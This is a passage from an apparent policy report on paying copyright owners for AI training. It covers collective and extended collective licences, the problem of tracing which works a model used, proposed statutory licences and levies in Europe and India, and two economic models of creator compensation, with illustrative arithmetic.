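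The buyers of these workplace licences are ordinary businesses, not AI developers. The licences could still help a small developer. A start-up that sells a tool for summarising documents its customers upload may not need its own licence if those customers already have one for that use. But the customers' licences do not let the start-up build a general-purpose model from the same journals.

The British licence comes closest to what a new developer of language models would need. The Copyright Licensing Agency created it with two bodies that represent publishers and authors, partly for owners who cannot negotiate their own deals. Gervais and Finlay cite it as part of a "major effort" to build a market, but they give no price and name no developer that has bought it.

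More is known about the prices and buyers of music licences. In 2024 GEMA proposed to charge providers 30% of their net income from generative AI, plus further payments when people later use the generated music. STIM launched its licence in September 2025, charging fees and a share of revenue. Its first licensee was Songfox, a Swedish start-up whose users make songs with AI, which shows that a small company can get a training licence from a collective before it is large enough to attract a lawsuit.

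Songfox makes music, so it needs a much narrower range of data than the developer of a general-purpose model. GEMA and STIM license songs but not recordings of them. A company that wants to train on recordings still has to negotiate with the record companies, and at GEMA's proposed rate it would already be paying nearly a third of its income for the songs alone.

### Extended collective licences

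An extended collective licence also covers owners who never joined the licensing organisation, though they can usually opt out. The law extends the licence only once a substantial number of owners in the same category have authorised the organisation to represent them. The Nordic countries have used this method for decades in fields such as broadcasting and education.

*Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) examines whether the method could work for AI training. Developers would need such a licence only if training involves copying that copyright law controls. International treaties leave it unclear whether temporary copies in a computer's memory count, but EU law explicitly covers them. EU law has an exception for some temporary copies, meant for uses like web browsing, but Axhamn thinks it probably does not cover machine learning.

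The exception for text and data mining reduces the amount of work for which developers would need an extended licence. Suppose 100 publishers have put their work online and 30 of them have reserved their rights. If the exception covers training, as the Advocate General advised in the Like Company case, a developer can already train on the other 70 publishers' work for free. An extended licence would help only with the 30. If 20 of them also opted out of that licence, the developer would gain access to ten more publishers' work.

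EU law also lets a country extend a licence only for uses within its own territory, so a Swedish licence would not cover copying in a German data centre. This limit matters less for a model built in one country for one language. Norwegian rights holders have allowed Norway's national library to train experimental models on nearly all books in Norwegian. A small market with well-organised rights holders seems the most promising place for an extended licence.

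Owners may still resist, because a right to opt out does not satisfy people who think developers should have to ask first. In 2024, Spain's government drafted rules for extended licences covering AI training. It withdrew them in January 2025 after many creators objected.

### The tracing problem

Even a collective with a complete mandate has to decide whom to pay. It can base payments for AI answers on a log of the articles the system retrieved. Training leaves no such record, because every text slightly adjusts the same set of numbers. Sag argues that current technology cannot determine which works shaped a model's output, or by how much.

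Sag imagines a collective like ASCAP for language models. Without data on use, it would have to divide its fees equally among everyone with a claim, including people who had written only a social media post. ASCAP pays members only once they have earned at least $100 for a cheque or $1 for a direct deposit. An AI collective would need a similar minimum, and Sag expects that only large owners, which already have private deals, would reach it. The fee would then work more like a tax on developers than a royalty.

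Suppose a collective has $1 billion a year to distribute and 500 million people have a claim. An equal split gives each of them $2, which could easily be less than the cost of checking who they are. The collective could instead pay by length. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it would pay $100 per million tokens. The author of a 100,000-word novel would get about $13, and the author of a 750-word blog post would get ten cents.

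Large owners would also have reason to dislike that rule. The New York Times archive, at about 7 billion tokens, would earn $700,000, while Amazon pays the Times at least $20 million a year. Unless the collective gave extra weight to quality, the Times would do better to stay out. There is no agreed way to measure quality, so the weights would depend on bargaining, in which large publishers have the most influence. That supports Sag's prediction about who would get the money, though for a different reason.

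A collective may not need exact tracing. American performing rights organisations already pay partly on estimates, especially for live music. Testing each author's work separately would be too expensive, but an AI collective could test how much worse a model performs without a whole group of works, such as medical journals, and divide that group's share among its authors by a simpler rule. STIM's licence relies on software that is supposed to link generated music to the songs behind it. The licence will test Sag's argument if outsiders can check the software's accuracy.

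Licence fees may reach the right publisher but still not reach the writer. Rijo (2026) makes this point in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* about licences under the EU's opt-out rule, where the fees go to rights holders who are not necessarily the authors.

### Whether collective licences can cover enough material

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, examined collective licensing for AI in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the summary in *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), she concluded that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but that transaction costs make collective licensing infeasible for individual authors without some intervention.

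In the conference talk *Generative AI*, Samuelson (2025) describes the practical obstacles to collective licensing. A developer would need permission from people all over the world who have posted something online, and it is often unclear who owns the rights. Outside music, the United States has few collecting societies that could manage the licences. Samuelson expects transaction costs to far exceed the payments, given how unclear it is what each work contributes to a model.

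Samuelson and Sag doubt that the CCC has permission from enough owners to license training at the scale developers need. Samuelson adds that the CCC does not hold the data. A developer that buys permission from a collective may still have no usable copy of the work, which helps explain why developers go directly to publishers. The ILC partly avoids this problem because its members' pages are already online and its standard includes tools for delivering paywalled material.

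Earlier American plans for new collective licences are not encouraging. After a judge rejected the Google Books settlement, the US Copyright Office proposed a collective licence that would have achieved something similar. According to Samuelson, the overwhelming majority of responses were negative.

Gervais and Finlay answer that collective licences exist because negotiating individually is so expensive. When permission costs more to arrange than it is worth, people either give up a useful activity or carry on without paying, and both outcomes cost owners money. Gervais and Finlay accept that direct deals work best for large, valuable catalogues, but for a developer that wants to train on millions of books, they recommend one blanket licence from an organisation of authors and publishers. This licence could also give developers some certainty across borders while courts in different countries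 reach conflicting decisions.

The CCC, which sells collective licences, published their paper. They concede some of Samuelson's points, writing that collecting societies will probably need clearer mandates for AI and better systems for tracking how models use works. In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, Smith (2025) is similarly optimistic, treating the lack of a standard arrangement as a sign that the market is young. In March 2026, the European Parliament urged the European Commission to facilitate voluntary collective licences, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

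The two sides partly have different material in mind. Books and journals have titles, publishers and usually known authors. The settlement with Anthropic covered about half a million books, so matching a large number of works to their owners is possible, if expensive. Forum posts, product reviews and abandoned blogs lack comparable identifying information. A collective licence for professional publishing therefore looks feasible, but Sag and Samuelson are more convincing about the open web. A developer could buy every collective licence on offer and still depend on fair use, or on the EU's exception, for most of its training data.

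### Effects on small developers

A collective licence would help a small developer most by reducing T, the cost of arranging licences. Arranging the 125 separate deals in Stratton's proposal would cost the illustrative entrant $12.5 million. Arranging one contract with a collective that represented all those sellers would cost $100,000. If the collective's fee were 2% of revenue, the entrant would owe another $1 million. The saving depends on open membership and a published price, but the ILC's price has so far been secret.

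This could matter in scientific publishing, where a few large publishers control much of the literature. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that relying on licences could reserve AI models trained on that literature for a few rich institutions. The article discusses collective licensing under official supervision as one alternative.

Without supervision, a collective can use its members' combined strength to overcharge. The ILC lets its members license their work elsewhere, as the consent decrees require of ASCAP. But unlike ASCAP, it is under no decree that obliges it to license every applicant, treat similar buyers alike or accept a fee set by a court. A search start-up would have no right to Yahoo's terms, even though Yahoo is a member of the collective and a potential competitor. Nothing suggests that the ILC has refused anyone, and Leeds says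 it wants new entrants, but it could change that policy.

Members' freedom to make direct deals protects large developers from high collective rates more than it protects small ones. If the collective raised its rate from 2% to 10%, a frontier developer could drop the licence and negotiate with the twenty publishers it most wanted. A start-up could not afford those negotiations, so it would have to pay the higher rate or do without the licence.

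The lack of ASCAP-style rules is mainly an American problem, because developers have more protection in Europe. EU law requires collecting societies to base their terms on objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and lets them offer special terms to a new type of online service without setting a precedent for other services. German societies must license the rights they manage to anyone on reasonable terms, and in Britain a tribunal can review the terms of a licensing scheme.

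American collectives also face antitrust risk when they set a joint price, and Samuelson asks whether they would need an exemption. *BMI v. CBS* suggests that a court would weigh the benefits of a blanket licence before ruling it unlawful. But the Court relied partly on the decrees that already restrained ASCAP, so a collective without such limits would have a weaker defence.

A successful collective could also weaken the fair use defence of developers that never buy from it, if courts follow *Texaco* and weigh the availability of an easy way to pay against fair use. A private deal between OpenAI and a newspaper does not show that a start-up could have bought the same rights, but a collective licence open to everyone comes much closer to showing this. Samuelson warns that if licences became mandatory, established companies would welcome the barrier to new competitors.

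Jing warns that collectives could make small developers worth suing, because a collective could offer a standard licence and cheaply bring standard claims against companies that refuse it. In the earlier example, a rights holder had little reason to spend $5 million on a lawsuit with expected damages of $500,000. If a collective could bring the same claim for $50,000, suing would be profitable.

The ILC's non-exclusive mandate may slow this down. As Sag notes in discussing Reddit, US law does not let a company sue over work for which it holds only a non-exclusive licence. The ILC presumably could not sue in its own name, though it could organise and pay for its members' lawsuits. It would also have to persuade courts that training or retrieval needs permission before many small companies would take its claims seriously.

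How much this would harm newcomers depends on the price of the licence. At 2% of revenue, a start-up with $1 million of revenue could buy a licence for $20,000 a year, and might welcome the legal certainty when seeking investors or customers. At 30%, it would owe $300,000 and could no longer count on being too small to sue.

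## Proposals for statutory licences and levies on AI developers

A voluntary collective can license only the work of owners who join it, and an American collective can refuse to license a developer. A statute could remove both limits by giving every developer permission to train at an official price. It could also impose a levy on AI companies for the benefit of creators, with or without changing what copyright allows. Most proposals for AI combine a statutory licence with a levy, and how much they would help a new developer depends on details such as which revenue counts and which works owners can still withhold.

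### The main designs

Peukert proposes the most conventional design, a statutory blanket licence to train on copyrighted material from the web, run by a public authority or a collecting society. A rate-setting body like the Copyright Royalty Board would review the fee periodically, using evidence about how much each type of data improves models. Larger developers would pay more of the total because they use more data and gain more from better models, though he gives no formula. Peukert discloses that Google and GitHub have supported his research with funding or data. He also belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, German collecting societies that could distribute the fees.

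García would let the government step in only after an exclusive deal. Under a "compulsory access license", an owner could sell exclusive rights for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could license the same content at a statutory rate, and the owner could not refuse. The rate would deliberately be somewhat worse than one the parties could negotiate in a well-functioning market. Economists call a rule like this, which pushes people to make their own arrangements, a penalty default. Owners could avoid the statutory rate by never selling exclusive rights.

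One of two European proposals to charge AI developers a share of revenue comes from Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral. In a March 2026 Financial Times op-ed, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, he complained that American and Chinese companies train under permissive rules while European developers face a fragmented legal environment. He wants every company that sells AI models in Europe to pay a levy that would fund new content and support cultural industries. He suggested a rate of 1% to 1.5% of revenue, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*. In return, developers would not be liable for training on anything accessible on the web. Private licences could continue alongside the levy.

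The think tank Open Future published a more detailed plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, on 10 November 2026. Under the plan, companies that sell access to models in the EU would pay a percentage of the revenue from those sales into a single EU fund, wherever they are based and wherever they trained the models. Copyright owners could no longer opt out of training on publicly available content, but they would have a claim to payment. They could not waive this claim, and collecting societies would manage it for them.

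Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, but takes sole responsibility for the plan. Both companies have an interest in the plan because they have released open-weight models, and it exempts open-source releases until someone sells access to the model.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence to train on any work the developer has accessed lawfully. The committee concluded that free exceptions, voluntary licences and extended collective licences each fell short of India's needs. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* reports that it also rejected a "zero-price licence", warning that free use would weaken the incentive to create. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* notes that payments under the licence would depend on revenue and go only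 to registered rights holders.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who sets the rate | Charged on | Exempt | Who gets the money | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert's blanket licence | Training on copyrighted web material | A rate-setting body | Unspecified, but larger developers pay more | Nobody named | Large and small owners | No |
| García's access licence | A developer's use of content after the exclusive period | A body such as the Copyright Royalty Board | Unspecified | Content never licensed exclusively | The content's owner | Not after the exclusive period |
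| Mistral's levy | Selling a model in Europe | Unspecified; 1–1.5% suggested | Revenue | Non-commercial providers | Cultural industries | Not for content open on the web |
| Open Future's plan | Selling model access in the EU | To be decided | EU revenue from model access | Research and open-source release | Creators, owners, libraries and similar bodies | Only by restricting access |
| India's mandatory licence | Commercial use of a trained model | The state | Revenue | Nobody named | Registered rights holders | No |

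### What the designs would mean for a newcomer

A developer with no sales would owe nothing under either European plan, so it could build a model before paying. At a rate of 1%, the illustrative entrant would owe $500,000 a year. It would also need no separate contracts for the material the plan covered, so both F and T in the entry condition would be small.

García's licence would help fewer newcomers because it applies only to exclusive deals, which appear to be rare. If a publisher sold its archive to three frontier developers for $50 million a year each, none of the deals would be exclusive, so a start-up could not use the licence to get a lower price. A most-favoured-customer clause would not trigger the licence either. A platform that keeps data for its own model, as Google does with YouTube videos, would apparently also be exempt because it has no exclusive contract with another company.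 The licence might still be worth having if it deterred companies from making more exclusive deals.

The burden of a percentage fee would depend largely on which revenue counts. Unless the law assigned a value to the models in Google's free search engine, a start-up that sells chatbot subscriptions could pay a larger share of its income than Google. Open Future seems to have this problem in mind, since it lists how to measure "deemed model access" as an unsettled question.

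The exemption for open-source releases would protect models that many newcomers depend on. A developer that gave away its weights would owe nothing, while a start-up that sold access to them would pay a levy on its own revenue. But a large company could release a model for free and profit from the cloud computing that customers use to run it. Open Future acknowledges that it has not settled where to draw the line for open models.

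The plan would also leave some of the most valuable material to private deals, because it would not cover paywalled content or change the existing rules for retrieval. A newcomer could train on the open web at a low price but would still have to negotiate for a medical archive or a live news feed. Owners would have a new reason to put up paywalls, since restricting access would be their only way to refuse training. If many did so, the right to train on publicly available content would cover less and less.

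### How far the money would go

Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies earn €20 billion a year from the revenue a levy covers. At 1%, they would pay €200 million. An equal split among ten million claimants would give each of them €20, before administration costs. The general formula is

**payment = (rR − A) / N**

where r is the rate, R is the revenue it applies to, A is the cost of administration and N is the number of claimants.

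If checking and paying each claimant cost €5, administration would take €50 million, a quarter of the fund, and leave €15 per person; at €20 per claimant, nothing would remain. These costs would be small relative to a payment of €1,000 per person, but paying that to ten million people would take €10 billion, half of the companies' revenue.

A minimum payment would reduce transfer costs. With a threshold of €50, nobody in the equal split would receive anything until the third year, when each balance reached €60 before costs. The fund would still have to keep ten million accounts and establish who owned them.

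Paying by volume makes the threshold more important. Suppose 100,000 claimants, 1% of the total, supplied half of the material. They would share €100 million, or €1,000 each, while the other 9.9 million would be due about €10 each and fall below the threshold. If the fund gave the unpaid half to the larger claimants, their payments would double to €2,000. The threshold, which is meant to save bank charges, would then move €100 million from small claimants to large ones. Carrying balances forward would avoid this, but small claimants would wait a long time to be paid.

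Spending the money on culture avoids most of these costs. The €200 million could pay for 10,000 grants of €20,000, though people whose work trained the models would have no claim to one. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) similarly supports a levy for a general "open information ecosystem fund" with no right to individual payment.

Open Future would give the larger part of the money to creators and owners, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. If that share were 30%, an illustrative figure, the equal payment would fall from €20 to €14.

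The largest publishers would gain little from a fund of this size. OpenAI alone pays News Corp about $50 million a year, roughly a fifth of what the illustrative levy would collect from all AI companies combined. Such publishers would have good reason to keep selling their best material privately.

### Two formal models of paying creators

Two recent economic models examine how payment affects creators' work and sales. Neither tests whether new AI developers can enter the market, but both are relevant to how a scheme should divide its money.

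*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares free use of content with strong individual copyright. In its basic model, a powerful AI company sets prices for content, and creators choose how much effort to put into it. Creators' works overlap, so selling one also gives the buyer part of what the others contain. Free use gives creators too little incentive to put in effort. Strong copyright also fails, even without the usual costs of negotiating, because a dominant buyer can profit by paying less and accepting lower quality.

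A simpler example shows why. Suppose each unit of effort adds 10 to a work's value, and e units of effort cost the creator e²/2. More effort is worthwhile until the next unit costs 10, so the ideal amount is 10. If the company pays w per unit, the creator will supply w units, and the company will earn

**profit = (10 − w) × w**

which is highest when w is 5. The creator therefore supplies only half the ideal effort, even though both sides agreed to the price.

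The most original creators fare worst in the model. The company prefers data typical of what people produce, so the underpayment is larger for unusual work, which Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty". When they extend the model over time, creators rely on the AI more as it improves, and their work becomes more alike, which makes the data for later AI models worse.

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to their contribution to the total benefit. Each creator receives a fixed sum plus an amount that rises in proportion to effort. This restores the ideal outcome if the intermediary has full information, but a real collecting society could not observe everyone's effort or trace each contribution. They therefore treat the intermediary as a benchmark, not a finished policy. Their result is a reason to doubt equal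 payments from a levy, because a flat €20 payment gives creators no incentive to make more original work.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock that sells creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and buyers with different tastes. Buyers can choose a creator's existing work or have the AI make something that fits their taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's output. Creators bear a cost to stay on the platform, and if they leave, they take their training data with them.

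Without compensation, creators must let the platform train on their work and earn money only from their own sales. With compensation, they can opt out, and those who contribute share part of the AI revenue equally:

**creator's income = α × (own sales + AI sales / n)**

where α is the share of revenue that the platform passes on and n is the number of contributing creators. Suppose α is one half and staying costs the weaker creator 10. Without compensation, that creator needs sales of 20 to stay, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work low enough to preserve those sales. With compensation, AI sales of 40 bring each of the two creators 10, so the weaker one can afford to stay without selling anything.

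The platform no longer needs to protect the weaker creator's sales, so it raises the price of creators' work. All of that creator's buyers leave, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators earn more overall and the total benefit rises, but buyers are worse off. As the AI improves, it eventually takes the whole market if creators are compensated, whereas they keep their sales if they are not. Luo and colleagues find that demand for creators' work can recover if prompting the AI takes enough effort. Paying creators by contribution instead of equally may drive out displaced creators whose data adds little.

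This result applies best to marketplaces that sell both human work and AI output. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, and a novelist cannot avoid a statutory licence by leaving a platform. A levy could still leave creators in a similar position, with an income from AI companies but a smaller audience.

### Objections and replies

Under a statutory licence, an artist who objects to AI can't keep their work out of training data. European Business Magazine calls Mistral's plan "less a peace treaty than a compulsory purchase order". Open Future replies that owners would keep control by deciding whether to make content publicly available. A newspaper can limit its articles to subscribers, but an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients can't easily withhold their work.

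A payment right that nobody can waive also limits people who want to give their work away. Belgium gives authors and performers such a right against streaming and content-sharing services, and the Advocate General who advised on the Like Company case considered it in November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) explains that he accepted such rights in principle but thought rights holders must still be able to authorise free use. His opinion does not bind the court, and EU legislators may have more freedom than Belgium's, but Open Future's unwaivable claim could face the same objection.

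Another objection is that publishers may get most of the money, as they can under voluntary licences. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor in Amsterdam whose paper Rijo describes, also sees weaknesses in the two usual remedies, which are a general levy for culture and a separate payment right for each creator.

The legal scholar Christophe Geiger proposes replacing the EU's opt-out with statutory payments that go directly to authors. According to Infojustice, he says European schemes of this kind sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers. An equal split of the illustrative fund would give authors €100 million. Record companies may resist direct payment, since subsidiaries of Sony, Universal and Warner have joined those of Google, Meta and Spotify in challenging the Belgian law.

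Critics also doubt that any official can find the right price. Mather Economics projected that collective licensing would bring in 15% to 35% of revenue, which is €3 billion to €7 billion on revenue of €20 billion. Mensch's lower rate would bring in €200 million on the same revenue. A rate that is too high could keep newcomers out, while one that is too low could leave owners stuck with low payments, as happened to songwriters. Peukert would rely on regular reviews of the rate. García's proposal doesn't depend on an accurate rate to discourage exclusive deals, but once the licence applied, a wrong rate would still cost owners or newcomers money.

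Treaties also restrict compulsory licences. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets a three-step test for exceptions to an author's right to control copying. An exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The convention separately allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recording music, which covers modern versions of the 1909 piano-roll licence, but it has no such provision for AI training.

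The second step may be the hardest for a statutory AI training licence to pass. If selling training rights is a normal way to earn money from a work, a compulsory licence conflicts with that market, and every new private deal strengthens this argument. Paying rightsholders makes the third step easier to pass. The report of the 1967 conference that adopted the test suggested that photocopying by industrial companies might not harm authors unreasonably if the law required fair payment.

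In the Like Company opinion, Szpunar concluded that the three-step test does not require a different reading of the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. This gives the European plans some support, but Open Future's proposed exception would lack the opt-out that the present one gives copyright owners.

The convention also generally requires countries to protect foreign authors as they protect their own. If Mistral's levy counted as payment for using works, American authors could object to a fund reserved for European culture. Governments could call it a tax instead, but then it would be harder to present as payment for permission to train.

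Others object to charging for training at all. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* argues that requiring payment before training impedes innovation, and looks for other ways to pay authors. Free training would also cost newcomers the least. Dai and colleagues reply that people will create less if AI companies can take their work without paying and sell a substitute. They see an early warning in the fall in traffic at Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, since chatbots became popular.

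Whether a levy helps competition therefore depends on what it replaces. A 1% levy would be much easier on a newcomer than a duty to get permission from every owner. If training would otherwise be free, the levy would add a modest cost, which might be worth paying for legal certainty and a steady supply of new work.

### Progress in India and the European Union

India's proposal has stalled since the committee published it. The government took comments until 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18. The committee had promised a second paper, on copyright in AI-generated content, by the same month. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that it had not produced one by October. The licence was in the first paper, so the delay does not directly affect it, but it remains a proposal.

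The Delhi High Court has taken a different view of the existing law. On 24 July 2026 it refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the judge's preliminary view that training on the articles did not infringe copyright. The judge also thought that needing licences from multiple sources would make it uneconomic to develop a language model. The committee's single licence would address that concern. But if later rulings confirm that training is already legal, adopting the licence would mean charging developers for something they can do for free.

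The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it asked for evidence on how to improve creators' pay while giving AI developers easier access to protected content, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. It received 442 responses, which MLex describes as "stubbornly divided".

A more specific consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists the use of copyrighted content in AI among its four topics but does not mention a levy or a statutory licence. A legislative proposal may follow in 2027, according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*, a notice from OPI, Greece's copyright organisation. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so any EU levy is probably several years away.
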